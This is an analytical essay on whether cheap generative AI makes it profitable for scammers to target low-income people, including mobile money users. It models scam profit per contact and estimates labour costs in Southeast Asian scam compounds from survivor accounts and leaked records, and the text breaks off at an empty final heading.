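# How Cheap Generative AI Changes the Economics of Fraud Against Low-Income People

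## Fraud against poor people and what AI might change

A scam is a fraud in which a deceived person willingly sends money or hands over personal information. Scams cost money to run because someone has to contact strangers and keep talking to those who answer, sometimes for months and often for no return. People with little to steal have often not been worth the expense. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, has made both the conversations and the fake material that supports them far cheaper to produce. If tailored messages and convincing media cost almost nothing, do scammers target people they used to ignore?

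There is little dispute that generative AI makes scams cheaper to run. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse", in which templates and ready-made services replace the skills once required to make a fake video, a fake voice or a good cover story. Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025), in *Scam GPT*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, also say that generative AI makes scamming easier and faster. But scammers can aim cheaper scams at anyone, including rich people, so the fall in cost alone doesn't settle how fraud against poor people will change.

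Here, "low-income people" means two overlapping groups, the poorer people in any country and most people in low- and middle-income countries. The question of how AI changes fraud applies to both, though mobile money matters mainly in the poorer countries.

### The frauds

The estimate covers four kinds of fraud, which differ a good deal in how much conversation they take.

In a romance-baiting scam, also called "pig butchering" because the scammer fattens the victim up first, the scammer builds affection and then sells a fake investment. The scammer sends a message that seems meant for someone else, chats with the victim for weeks, and then recommends a sham trading platform. A victim who tries to withdraw the money may be told to pay fees or taxes. The person typing is often held captive in a scam compound, a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run online fraud. These compounds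 are mostly in Southeast Asia. Swartz and colleagues describe shifts of 12 to 18 hours, with workers already using AI translation and large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, as in ChatGPT).

A task scam is a fake job in which the victim does trivial work, sees earnings mount up on a screen, and then has to pay to release them. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) classified scams using 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Two of their categories resemble task scams: fake jobs that charge for training or equipment, and "trial" work for which the pay never arrives. They observe that job seekers short of money will pay fees for a chance at a job, so poverty can make this fraud easier.

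Advance-fee scams ask for a small payment now for goods or money that never come, and a handful of messages can be enough to carry one out. The bait may be a lottery prize, a grant, a scholarship, or an item on an online marketplace for which the buyer pays only the delivery. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines the marketplace version with an LLM as the seller.

Impersonators pose as a relative in trouble, an official, or the staff of a mobile money provider. *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Winters, 2025), describes a woman who got a call from her daughter's number and sent $1,500 because she believed her daughter needed bail. The voice was an AI imitation. Fake officials tend to frighten victims with talk of unpaid tax or an arrest warrant, and fake provider staff can exploit a victim's unfamiliarity with the service.

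### How mobile money works, and why a transfer is hard to undo

Mobile money is an account with a phone company or similar provider that people use through a phone menu or app and local cash agents, without needing a bank account. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) counts 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, 593 million of them active in a given month, and 30 million agents. Almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no formal account other than mobile money in 2024.

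U4's *What are AML/CFT risks of mobile money services*, a briefing on money laundering and terrorist finance from an anti-corruption research centre, explains how mobile money works. A new customer takes an identity document to an agent, typically a small shopkeeper, who opens a wallet tied to the customer's phone number. The customer gives the agent cash, and the same amount appears in the wallet. To send money, the customer needs only the recipient's phone number, the amount and a PIN, and can use the most basic handset. The recipient gets the money at once and can spend it, send it on, or collect it as cash from another agent.

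In most of the frauds above, victims send the money from their wallets themselves. *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies* (Wambugu, 2024), a study for the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, gives typical cases. In one, a text message tells customers they have won a prize in the provider's own promotion and asks for a processing fee. In another, a caller claiming to work for the provider talks the customer through some "codes", supposedly to update the account, and the codes send the customer's money away. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a third, in which someone asks the customer to refund a payment they say was sent by mistake.

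Several features of the service help the thief. Wambugu points out that phone numbers run in sequence, so a fraudster can guess them without knowing whom he is calling. That keeps down the reach cost, the cost of putting one message, call or advert in front of one person. Many customers read poorly, and in Pakistan some hand their phones to agents to carry out transactions for them. The sums are small by a bank's standards, so police may not take them seriously, and few victims pursue a case to the end. All of this was true before LLMs, so some frauds on poor people may have been cheap enough to be profitable without AI.

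Getting the money back is hard, partly because of how reversals work. On M-PESA, the largest Kenyan service, a customer can request a reversal by text message, app or chat, but according to Safaricom's *M-PESA Reversal*, the operator asks the recipient for consent before completing it. This is reasonable when the recipient is a stranger who got the money by accident, but a thief will refuse. The Kenyan newspaper People Daily reports that Safaricom then advises customers to approach the recipient directly or go to the police, and that a reversal is impossible once the recipient has withdrawn the cash. Tanzanian users can likewise undo a mistaken transfer only while the money is still in the recipient's account, The Chanzo reports. Thieves therefore have a strong reason to empty the account quickly. CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* (2015) reports that even with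 honest mistakes, the money had gone by the time most customers got through to the helpline.

Letting senders cancel payments also lets them cheat recipients. Kenyan traders complained of customers who paid, took the goods and reversed the payment, and Business Today reports that many of these traders stopped accepting mobile money. In 2017, an ITU focus group recommended that transfers between individuals be reversible only with the recipient's consent wherever the sender can check the recipient first. M-PESA has such a check, called Hakikisha, which displays the recipient's name before the customer confirms. It catches mistyped numbers but does much less for a customer who intends to pay that recipient, especially as fraudsters register wallets under stolen or invented identities.

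### Three expectations

Cheap conversation might change who gets defrauded in either of two directions, or hardly at all.

One expectation is that scams will spread down the income scale to people who were not previously worth the labour. This argument came before the evidence. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that scammers were limited by the labour of persuading people who replied to send money, not by a lack of replies. They drew on the researcher Cormac Herley, who explained in 2012 that emails from Nigerian princes were so obviously false because an absurd story puts off everyone except the most gullible, saving the scammer from long conversations that bring in no money. This is a form of triage, or dropping people early because they seem too sceptical or too poor to be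 worth the time. If an LLM handles the conversations, they take almost none of the scammer's time, so there is little reason for triage. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) accordingly forecasts many more scammers and many more victims.

Schneier and Raghavan were writing about doubtful people, however, and their argument doesn't automatically extend to poor people. A long conversation with a doubter who has savings is worthwhile if it succeeds. With a poor person it may not be, even then, because other costs remain and the takings are small. Swartz and colleagues do think the threshold has dropped, and say that voice cloning and automation have made it profitable to take "relatively small sums". Their example is a fake kidnapping that brought in $750. U4 reports that an average remittance from abroad to Kenya, $85, came to about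 60% of the average monthly income there, and at that ratio $750 is more than five months' income. A theft that is small for an American can therefore be far more than most mobile money users could pay. The argument that fraud will spread to poorer people depends on whether the threshold has fallen to amounts they can pay, which is a matter of arithmetic.

Others would expect scammers to use AI to shift toward richer targets. The same tools that write a cheap text message can also research a wealthy person, imitate a colleague's face and voice, and hold a fluent conversation in the target's language. Swartz and colleagues contrast mass scams with highly targeted ones. Their example of a targeted scam is the one against the engineering firm Arup, where an employee joined a video call with what looked like his own executives and then transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 payments.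 One success of that size brings in as much as a great many processing fees. Some fraudsters make a related argument on the underground forums that Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. These people, who work in romance fraud and the sale of fake sexual contact, reason that a flood of chatbots makes customers wary and so raises the value of a real human being. They discuss making fewer, more careful approaches at a higher price.

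If conversations are almost free, a scammer can target rich and poor people at once. Scammers would therefore shift toward richer victims only if something else stayed scarce, perhaps skilled people to close the deal or the accounts of money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. A scammer with a limited number of usable accounts would rather use them for large thefts than small ones.

The remaining view is that AI will change little, because writing messages was never the obstacle. Hughes and colleagues note that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts and templates. In their account, growth is held back by the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and customer management, which police, platforms and payment firms try to make harder. Winters describes a "scam stack" that combines AI-made content with data brokers, bulk messaging services and payment companies.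 Making the content cheaper does not reduce the cost of the other parts. *I Do Intend to Deliver* points out that a scammer who uses an LLM still pays for the computing in every conversation, including those with people who never send money. Where trafficked workers do the typing, their labour may already cost so little that replacing it with AI would save little.

I would not rely too heavily on the forum evidence, though. Hughes and colleagues studied the cybercrime underground and excluded serious organised crime, which includes the large compounds that run romance-baiting. And if "customer management" includes keeping hundreds of victims in conversation, an LLM might take over that job.

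### What would tell them apart

The estimate starts with a formula for a scam's profit per person approached (its unit economics). The formula uses measured figures for what human labour costs a scam operation, what poor people already lose, what an AI conversation costs and how often it ends in payment, and which costs remain when the conversation is nearly free. Solving for the amount stolen gives the break-even loss, L*, the smallest sum stolen per victim at which a scam covers its costs. A comparison with the people scammers now target tests this result. The remaining steps convert money lost into harm at different incomes and look for measures that raise L* again.

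The idea that fraud is spreading to poorer people would be better supported if L* was once above what a low-income person could lose and is now below it. That requires a large fall in the cost of conversation and an LLM that gets people to pay nearly as often as a human scammer does. Evidence on targeting would also have to show more low-income victims, and long-conversation scams appearing in countries and languages that scammers used to skip.

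If scammers are shifting toward richer victims, L* might fall just as far. But they would earn much more by using a scarce input, such as a mule account or an hour of skilled human work, on a rich victim than on a poor one, and most of the growth in losses would come from large thefts.

If conversation turns out to be a minor part of a scam's total cost, L* will barely move, and fraud against poor people will most likely change little. Little change could also mean that L* was already below poor people's balances before LLMs arrived. Scammers would then already have had reason to defraud them, and cheaper conversation would add little to it. This second explanation is more plausible for a text message about a processing fee than for a two-month courtship, so the calculation of L* has to treat short and long scams separately.

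## The profit on one attempted fraud, written as a formula

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains the Nigerian emails with a small model of how an attacker picks targets, and the formula for a scam's profit extends that model. The model divides a population into viable targets, who yield money if attacked, and everyone else. The attacker can't be sure who is viable until he attacks. The people he attacks for nothing are his false positives. In an email scam, they are the people who reply and talk for a while but never pay. The money from those who do pay has to cover the time he spends on false positives.

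### When attacking everyone pays

Herley calls the share of viable people in the population the victim density, d. An attempt costs C, and a viable person yields a net gain of G. If the attacker goes after everybody, he gains G from a fraction d of them and loses C on the rest, so he makes money only if

d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what an attempt costs.

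An attacker who can't meet that condition has to choose whom to attack. He can rank people by signs such as their address or job, but he will make mistakes, and mistakes matter more as viable people get rarer. In Herley's example, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is viable, he earns most by attacking 82% of the viable people and 18% of the others. When one in a hundred is viable, he earns most by attacking 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others. This tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. At still lower densities, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, Herley finds that a tenfold fall can cut the number of victims about a thousandfold.

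In the equation behind these figures, a lower cost per attempt has much the same effect as a higher density. If an attempt costs a tenth as much at the lower density and the gain stays the same, the attacker again profits most by targeting about 80% of the viable people. He finds about 2.4 times as many victims and bothers about 13 times as many people who will never pay.

Herley stresses that "rich does not mean viable". Billionaires are easy to identify, but an attacker also has to get their money out irreversibly. Poor people have less to take, but a mobile money transfer that the attacker can cash within minutes is easier to keep than a payment that a bank might reverse.

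The far-fetched email screens out people who would see through the scam before the scammer has spent any time on them. Herley cites a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of which mentioned Nigeria and another 34% of which mentioned another West African country. A more believable email would draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley argues that the extra false positives, people who reply but never pay, would cancel out the gain.

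His evidence for this is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he counts the emails scammers send but has no data on which ones succeed. The Nigerian story might be what poorly funded beginners copy. Even so, the arithmetic of false positives holds for any scam in which first contact takes little effort and the conversation that follows takes a lot.

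### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains why the cost per person matters so much. It separates attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked from those that take effort for each person. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour on each target would reach only 386 people for $2,800 of her time at the minimum wage. To compete, she has to look for people with far more than average to steal and needs a way to identify them, so most people are not worth her time.

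Florêncio and Herley (2011) similarly argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that mass attacks must be profitable on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

The margins in mass attacks can be tiny. Herley estimates that personal details might make a spam email 4.5 times as effective, but that in the $2,800 campaign this would justify spending less than $0.00002 extra per email. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested emails that an AI system had researched and written for each recipient. Recipients clicked on 54% of them, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails, also a 4.5-fold improvement. Each email cost roughly four cents,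 about 2,000 times Herley's limit. Personalising emails with AI is very cheap compared with human labour, but it still costs far more than spam, so a scammer has to expect much more money from each recipient than the spammers did.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe how hackers have had to choose between reaching many targets and working closely on a few, and argue that LLMs could let them do both. Frauds that take long conversations already combine the two. The Nigerian scam, as Herley notes in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, starts as a mass mailing and then turns into work on one person at a time. A formula for its profit therefore needs one cost for the mailing and another for the conversation.

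### The formula, term by term

The scammer pays a reach cost, a, to put a message in front of one person, whether or not that person reads it. A share r of the people reached reply (the reply rate), and talking to each of them costs c in labour or computing (the conversation cost). A share q of those who reply go on to pay (the conversion rate). Each payer loses L in total, counting every instalment and release fee.

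The scammer keeps (1 − m)L after paying the cash-out share, m, to the people who move and launder the money. Each victim also adds a penalty cost, s, which is the expected cost of arrest, blocked numbers and banned accounts.

A victim is therefore worth (1 − m)L − s. Someone who replies is worth q times that amount, less the cost of the conversation. Someone who merely receives the message is worth r times the value of a reply, less the reach cost:

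profit per person reached = r[q((1 − m)L − s) − c] − a

Setting the profit to zero and solving for L gives the break-even loss:

L* = [(a/r + c)/q + s] / (1 − m)

The term a/r is the cost of getting one reply. Adding c gives the cost of one reply and the conversation that follows. Only a few conversations end in payment, so dividing by q gives the cost per payment. The penalty cost is then added. Dividing by (1 − m) accounts for the launderers' cut, since the victim has to lose more than the scammer needs to keep.

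Herley's condition is a special case of this formula. If reaching people is free, his density is the conversion rate q, his C is c, and his G is the gain from a victim after all costs. The profit is then positive exactly when q > c/(G + c).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a message costs one cent, one person in a hundred replies, a worker's conversation costs $4, and one conversation in twenty ends in payment. Each reply then costs $1, or $5 with the conversation, and each victim costs $100. With a penalty cost of $5 and a launderers' cash-out share of 30%, the break-even loss L* is $105/0.7, or $150. If an LLM holds the conversation for ten cents and is just as persuasive, the cost of a victim falls to $22 and L* to about $39. L* falls only about fourfold, although the conversation costs 40 times less, because the reach cost, the penalty and the cash-out share are unchanged. If the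 LLM persuades only half as many people, L* is $70.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* names three conditions under which an AI-run delivery-fee scam could be profitable: very cheap computing (a low c), conversations mostly with people who will pay (a high q), or a payoff large enough to cover the conversations with those who don't (a high L). Its experiment covered only the conversation. A real scammer would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money, which the formula accounts for through a, s and m.

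The formula leaves out spending that comes before the first message, such as building a website. Carlini and colleagues subtract this development cost from the total profit on all victims. Here it is simpler to divide the spending by the number of people reached and add the result to a. Heiding and colleagues calculate a different break-even point, the number of people a phishing campaign must reach before it makes money, which is 2,859 when conversion is high. L* is the break-even amount stolen per victim, and a campaign of any size can steal less than that.

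The terms also affect one another. A scammer who asks for more will probably persuade fewer people, and someone with $30 can't pay $150 without borrowing, so each L* applies to a particular pitch and group. The cash-out share, m, may also change. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that accounts and traffic are cheap and easy to expand, while channels for turning theft into cash are scarce and slow to grow. If AI produced many more victims and the supply of mules didn't keep up, mules could charge more, and a higher m would push L* back up.

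### Two reasons for ignoring poor people

Scammers might ignore a poor person because the attempt would cost more than it brings in. In the example above, that is true of anyone who can lose less than $150. Scammers might also ignore someone who would be profitable, because they have a limited number of workers, and those workers can spend all their time on richer people.

Suppose the $4 conversation takes an hour, and a worker can spend it on someone who would lose $200 or someone who would lose $1,000. Both groups cost the same to reach, reply equally often and are equally easy to persuade. After all costs, the average profit is $1.75 for an hour spent on the poorer person and $29.75 for an hour spent on the richer one. The poorer person's loss is above the break-even point, but a manager would still skip them as long as enough richer people reply to fill the worker's time.

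Economists call the forgone $29.75 an opportunity cost, the value of the next-best use of the hour. Adding it to c gives the threshold that applies when labour is scarce:

L* = [(1 + 4 + 29.75)/0.05 + 5] / 0.7 = $1,000

The result equals what the richer person would lose. When the groups differ only in how much they can pay, a scammer with too few workers has no reason to accept less from one group than from the other.

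Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, argues in the podcast *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar* that North Korean hackers have concentrated on cryptocurrency exchanges because their resources are finite and exchanges are the most lucrative targets. With LLMs, he says, attackers are "no longer blocked on the amount of cognition available", and ordinary people become worth the effort. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) similarly predicts that smaller victims will become worthwhile targets for extortion gangs. Both arguments are about incentives, and neither source measures whom attackers now pursue.

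The distinction matters most where labour is already cheap. If a compound's trafficked workers cost it nothing, the conversation cost is zero and the break-even loss in the example falls from $150 to about $36. But an hour spent on a richer person is now worth $33.75, so the threshold with scarce labour remains $1,000. An LLM that costs ten cents per conversation is more expensive than the unpaid worker, but it cuts the threshold from $1,000 to $39 because talking to a poor person no longer uses an hour that a worker could spend on a richer one. Comparing the price of an LLM with a scam worker's wage can therefore badly understate the change.

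This argument depends on labour having been scarce. A compound that could add workers freely would keep adding them until the last hour earned no more than it cost, and by then its workers would already be talking to everyone above $150. Something must limit hiring, such as the difficulty of recruiting people who write good English or of housing and guarding them. The argument also requires enough rich people who reply. Rich people may become harder to persuade as more scammers target them, so an hour spent on them would earn less and poorer people would become worth the time even without AI.

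Observing what scammers do in quiet periods would help to separate the two explanations. If poor people bring in less than it costs to talk to them, an idle worker will still drop them, but if labour is scarce, an idle worker will talk to them until a more profitable target replies. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which used an automated "victim" to talk to scammers, found Nigerian scammers using the codeword "alaye" to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. This shows that they value their time, but not whether they save it to reduce wages or to free workers for more profitable targets.

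Some other input can also stay scarce when a scammer uses an LLM. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the limiting factor in stealing bank passwords is recruiting money mules, each of whom is usable only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers. If a scammer is short of usable accounts, the opportunity cost of using one belongs in s because it arises once per victim. In the example, this cost puts the threshold back at $1,000 even if conversations are free. A mobile money wallet that can take hundreds of small payments before anyone blocks it would limit the scammer much less.

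### Does the implausible opening still have a purpose?

Herley considers the case where an attack costs nothing. The attacker then profits from any viable victim and has little reason to limit the attacks. If conversations become almost free, the absurd email seems to lose its purpose. Schneier and Raghavan also argue that far more people would believe a subtle, flexible scammer than one posing as the king of Nigeria.

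The formula can be used to compare a believable opening with an implausible one. Suppose the believable opening has the rates used so far, a 1% reply rate and 5% conversion. The implausible opening gets a tenth as many replies, but a quarter of the people who reply pay. It produces half as many victims, as Herley would expect, with far fewer wasted conversations. The table shows the results for a million people reached when each victim loses $150. The figures are again invented, and the LLM is assumed to be as persuasive as the worker.

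| Opening | Who talks | Cost per victim | L* | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | Worker, $4 | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Implausible | Worker, $4 | $56 | $87 | $11,000 |
| Believable | LLM, $0.10 | $22 | $39 | $39,000 |
| Implausible | LLM, $0.10 | $40 | $65 | $14,900 |

The implausible opening is more profitable with paid workers, but the believable one becomes more profitable once a conversation costs less than about $2.80, as it does with an LLM. With an LLM, the believable opening also has the lower break-even loss, so switching to it would in itself make it profitable to target poorer people.

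Conversations are not a scammer's only expense. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that every attack costs something, since otherwise attackers would hit every target continuously and spam would drown out all other traffic. Messages, phone numbers and adverts cost money each time a scammer uses them, and a scammer who contacts the same people repeatedly pays again for each attempt, probably for fewer replies. These costs are a reason to send fewer messages, but not to make them absurd. If reaching people is expensive, a believable opening makes more sense because it turns more of the messages into replies.

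The risk of exposure gives scammers a stronger reason to keep using Herley's filter, the implausible opening. His model treats the risk of arrest as negligible and has no term for blocked accounts. But in the example, the believable opening starts 10,000 conversations per million people, and 9,500 of them end without payment, compared with 750 for the implausible opening. Some of those 9,500 people will realise what is happening and report the number or the account. The penalty cost s is counted per victim, so it has to include the damage done by the people who never paid, who outnumber victims 19 to 1 at 5% conversion. If each of them cost the scammer on average more than about $2.75 in lost accounts and numbers, the implausible opening would again be more profitable, even with an LLM handling the conversations. It would then serve to keep away people who might report the scam, rather than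 to save labour.

People may also learn to defend themselves as they see more phishing, which would lower its returns. Heiding and colleagues note that their profit estimate ignores this possibility. In the formula, r and q would fall as believable scams became common, and L* would rise for every scammer, including those who had sent few messages. No single scammer has much reason to send fewer messages to protect the others' returns. Digitopoly's *Why don't scammers say they are from somewhere else?*, a 2012 reply to Herley, suggests that a flood of obvious scams may instead make subtler ones look genuine. If so, crude emails would remain useful to anyone sending better ones, whatever a conversation costs.

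## Measuring what human labour costs a scam operation

The $4 cost per conversation in the worked example was invented. To replace it, an analyst needs to know a scam worker's hourly cost and how many people the worker deals with in an hour. Scam compounds don't publish accounts, but former workers have described their quotas, and payroll sheets, a lease and papers left in a bombed compound help estimate the rest.

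### Pay

Hansen (2026), in *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds*, describes Akshit, an Indian man with experience in banks and call centres whose recruiter sold him to a Cambodian compound for $5,000. Each member of his team had to bring in $10,000 a month, and those who did received $800 plus a rising share of anything above the target. The chats ran from 10:30 a.m. to 2 a.m., seven days a week. At 15 hours a day that is about 455 hours a month, so a worker who exactly met the target earned about $1.76 an hour.

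The payroll sheets that Akshit showed Hansen record a few payouts of more than $5,000 but many in the low hundreds, and workers who missed the target received reduced pay or none. A worker paid $300 a month earned 66 cents an hour. Akshit also estimated that 40% of the people in his compound worked there willingly and earned around $5,000 a month, which would bring the average close to $5 an hour even if everyone else got $300 a month. Hansen suspects that this estimate is exaggerated, and it is hard to reconcile with the few payouts of that size in the payroll sheets.

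How the compound pays its workers matters as well as how much. The $800 is 8% of the $10,000, and a worker who brings in nothing may get nothing, so the pay is more like a commission than a wage. The operator pays no commission when a conversation fails, so in the formula this pay behaves like the cash-out share m, a share of the stolen money, rather than the conversation cost c. If all pay worked this way, the 30% for launderers in the invented example would become 38% for launderers and workers together, and c would still include the cost of keeping the worker at the desk but no pay.

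### The costs around the pay

Hansen lists housing, food, security, transport and the salaries of team leaders and managers as fixed costs, and describes them as high. In his view, forced labour makes the business profitable.

The purchase price of a worker is one such cost. Spread over a year of work, Akshit's $5,000 adds 92 cents an hour, or twice that if he had left after six months. Skilled Mandarin speakers sell for $10,000 to $30,000, or $1.83 to $5.49 an hour over a year, according to Franceschini and Li's *Scam Factories*, a series based on interviews with nearly 100 survivors. Compounds recover some of this money by reselling workers to each other, demanding ransoms ($20,000 for one couple) and billing workers for their keep. One itemised bill that Franceschini and Li reproduce includes $410 for drinking water and $1,000 for breathing the sea air. If a worker's family pays a ransom,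 it may cover the full purchase price.

Evidence on rent comes from Royal Hill, a casino compound on Cambodia's border with Thailand that the Thai military bombed in December 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) describes financial statements, found among papers left on the floors, which show that the site's managers let space to separate gangs for several thousand dollars a month each. Some gangs were behind with the rent. A few months later, Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026) reported a lease for three of the buildings at $200,000 a month. A building in an upscale part of Phnom Penh, about as large as the biggest of the three, was on offer for $25,000 a month. The tenant was therefore paying at least $125,000 a month above the market price, presumably for seclusion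 and a landlord who would tolerate the business.

Even that rent is small per worker. Thai security forces say the fenced part of the site housed about 3,000 people. If they all lived in the three leased buildings, the rent came to $67 per person per month, or 15 cents for each hour worked. If only half did, it came to about 30 cents an hour.

Supervision probably costs much more. A staff chart that Franceschini and Li obtained for one compound in Myanmar shows one head of department, 11 core managers, 38 team leaders and 244 scammers, or about one supervisor for every five scammers. The supervisors' pay is unknown. If it averaged $5,000 a month, the figure Akshit gave for willing workers, supervision would add $2.25 to the cost of each hour a scammer works, more than the scammer's own pay.

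| Cost per scammer | Basis | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $800 a month for meeting the target | 1.76 |
| Purchase | $5,000 spread over a year | 0.92 |
| Rent | $200,000 a month shared by 3,000 people | 0.15 |
| Supervisors | 50 for 244 scammers, at an assumed $5,000 a month | 2.25 |
| Total | | 5.08 |

The total is nearly three times the pay, and it leaves out food, guards, equipment and bribes. It also combines figures from different compounds in two countries, and its largest item depends on an assumption. A range of $4 to $6 an hour is about as precise as the evidence allows.

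### From an hour to a conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of romance-baiting, describes workers managing dozens of conversations at once. One survivor quoted in *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026) received a thick stack of scripts to memorise and 20 phones for posing as different people.

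A worker's quota gives a rough idea of how many people that worker handles. An employee of a Cambodian compound told Franceschini and Li that each worker had to bring in $10,000 a month and entice two or three new victims a day, or 60 to 90 a month. A worker costs the compound about $5 an hour, or roughly $2,300 a month, so each new victim costs it between $25 and $40. Counting pay alone, the cost is between $9 and $13.

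Most of these people can't have paid much, if anything. Akshit's victims usually lost a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 a victim, a worker needs only three or four victims a month to reach $10,000, which is about 4% to 6% of the people the quota requires. That is close to the 5% conversion rate in the invented example, but it is based on what managers hope for, and the targets may come from two different compounds.

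The cost per paying victim (c/q) is more reliable than the cost per conversation (c) because it doesn't depend on who counts as having replied. Counting everyone who answers a first message lowers c and q in the same proportion, so c/q doesn't change. For a worker who meets the target with victims who lose $3,000 each, c/q is about $690, or $240 counting only the worker's pay.

If a worker finds only one such victim a month, pay drops to perhaps $300 but the other costs remain, so that victim costs the compound about $1,800. If launderers took 30% of the $3,000 stolen, the compound would keep less than $300 after these costs. Margins that small would explain the overdue rents at Royal Hill, where a notebook entry from October 2025 records that callers had met "only abuse and scam answers".

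The $10,000 target seems ambitious given national figures. Hansen puts the revenue of Cambodia's scams at $12.9 billion in 2023, and Reuters reports that more than 100,000 people left the country's compounds during the recent crackdown. If 100,000 people worked there in 2023, they brought in an average of about $10,750 a month each. The workforce was probably larger, which would make the average lower.

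These figures are for long frauds. Hansen reports that victims first paid around $250 and that the sums grew from there. That first payment wouldn't cover the $690, so the compound makes its money from people who pay again and loses money on anyone who has only $250. A short fraud, such as a ten-minute call from a fake mobile money agent, costs about 85 cents in labour at $5 an hour, and the caller doesn't need a compound.

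The weakest part of this estimate is the number of hours a worker spends on each person, which payroll sheets don't record but leaked chat logs could show. According to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*, a worker in a compound in the Golden Triangle, where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet, sent the WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg recordings that became 4,000 pages of minute-by-minute conversations between workers and their bosses. Anyone with time-stamped records like these could count how long workers spent on people who paid and on people who did not.

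### Whom the workers dropped

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe. The sample therefore leans towards people who got out, and they may remember the work differently from those who stayed by choice.

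The interviews divide romance-baiting into three stages: sorting the replies to mass messages, building trust, and extracting the money, for which workers hand the victim over to someone else. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the extraction, along with management, laundering and technical work. (Franceschini and Li are co-authors of the study, and their staff chart of 294 people may describe the same operation, so the two sources don't confirm each other.)

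Operators start sorting targets in the first few messages. A Malaysian survivor said that workers had to find out a person's age, job, city, family background and investment experience, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Operators dropped people for having "limited means", and also for replying rarely, staying doubtful or failing to form a bond. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to the time and labour needed to build trust. Their findings are the best direct evidence that the cost of labour kept poor people out of long scams. The papers at Royal Hill also support this. One profile, of a 73-year-old Japanese man, listed his bank balance alongside his phone number.

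That leaves open whether poor people would cost more than they brought in or would only bring in less than someone else. The quota suggests that the first was true of the poorest people and the second of people with somewhat more money. A worker who has to make $10,000 in 455 hours has to average $22 an hour. Someone who could lose $1,500 would more than cover the $690 that a paying victim costs, even after launderers took 30%, but would still put the worker behind schedule, because meeting the quota takes victims who lose about twice as much for the same effort. Someone who could lose $300 wouldn't cover the cost. The worker, who faces fines or beatings for missing the target, has reason to drop both. This calculation assumes that rich and poor people are equally easy to persuade, which nobody has measured inside a compound.

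But captive labour did reach people of modest means. Dara, Nguyen and Dickison, reporting for the Cambodian news outlet VOD, reviewed about 14,000 leaked messages from an operation that targeted people in Vietnam in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. One victim deposited 20 million dong, about $850, and then had to pay a fee to withdraw the supposed profits. Another sent a photo of a bicycle and said it was all they had left after pawning their household registration book. Workers were told, "If the customer has no ability to play anymore, drop them", so they screened out victims after their money was gone rather than before.

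The operation saved labour in a way that may explain this. Workers put a handful of victims into group chats with other scammers, who posed as happy investors while a "teacher" announced the earnings three times a day, so one performance served several victims. According to the instructions, adverts that drew people into fake investment groups found more people than chatting to them directly, but brought in little revenue.

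Language probably mattered too. The Vietnamese workers defrauded people in their home country, and Akshit wrote to southern Indians in English and Hindi. A worker who can't write to rich foreigners gives up less by spending an hour on someone poorer at home. The threshold for "limited means" would then depend on whom else the worker could write to, and it would rise once translation software let workers write to people in richer countries.

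Senior staff are the other scarce input. All the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed stressed that skilled specialists take over when it is time to extract the money, since one mistake then can waste weeks of work. If so, free conversation only moves the screening of victims to a later stage, and a poor person might reach the handover only to be passed over for someone richer. Akshit's account differs. He was an ordinary worker, and the "killer" who closed the deal was one of three roles he switched between. The size of the theft may explain the difference. Akshit's victims usually lost a few thousand dollars, while Gressel and colleagues describe losses that frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands. An operation could keep its best closers for large sums and leave small thefts, the kind that matter for poor people, to ordinary workers.

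### Why captive workers looked cheaper than AI

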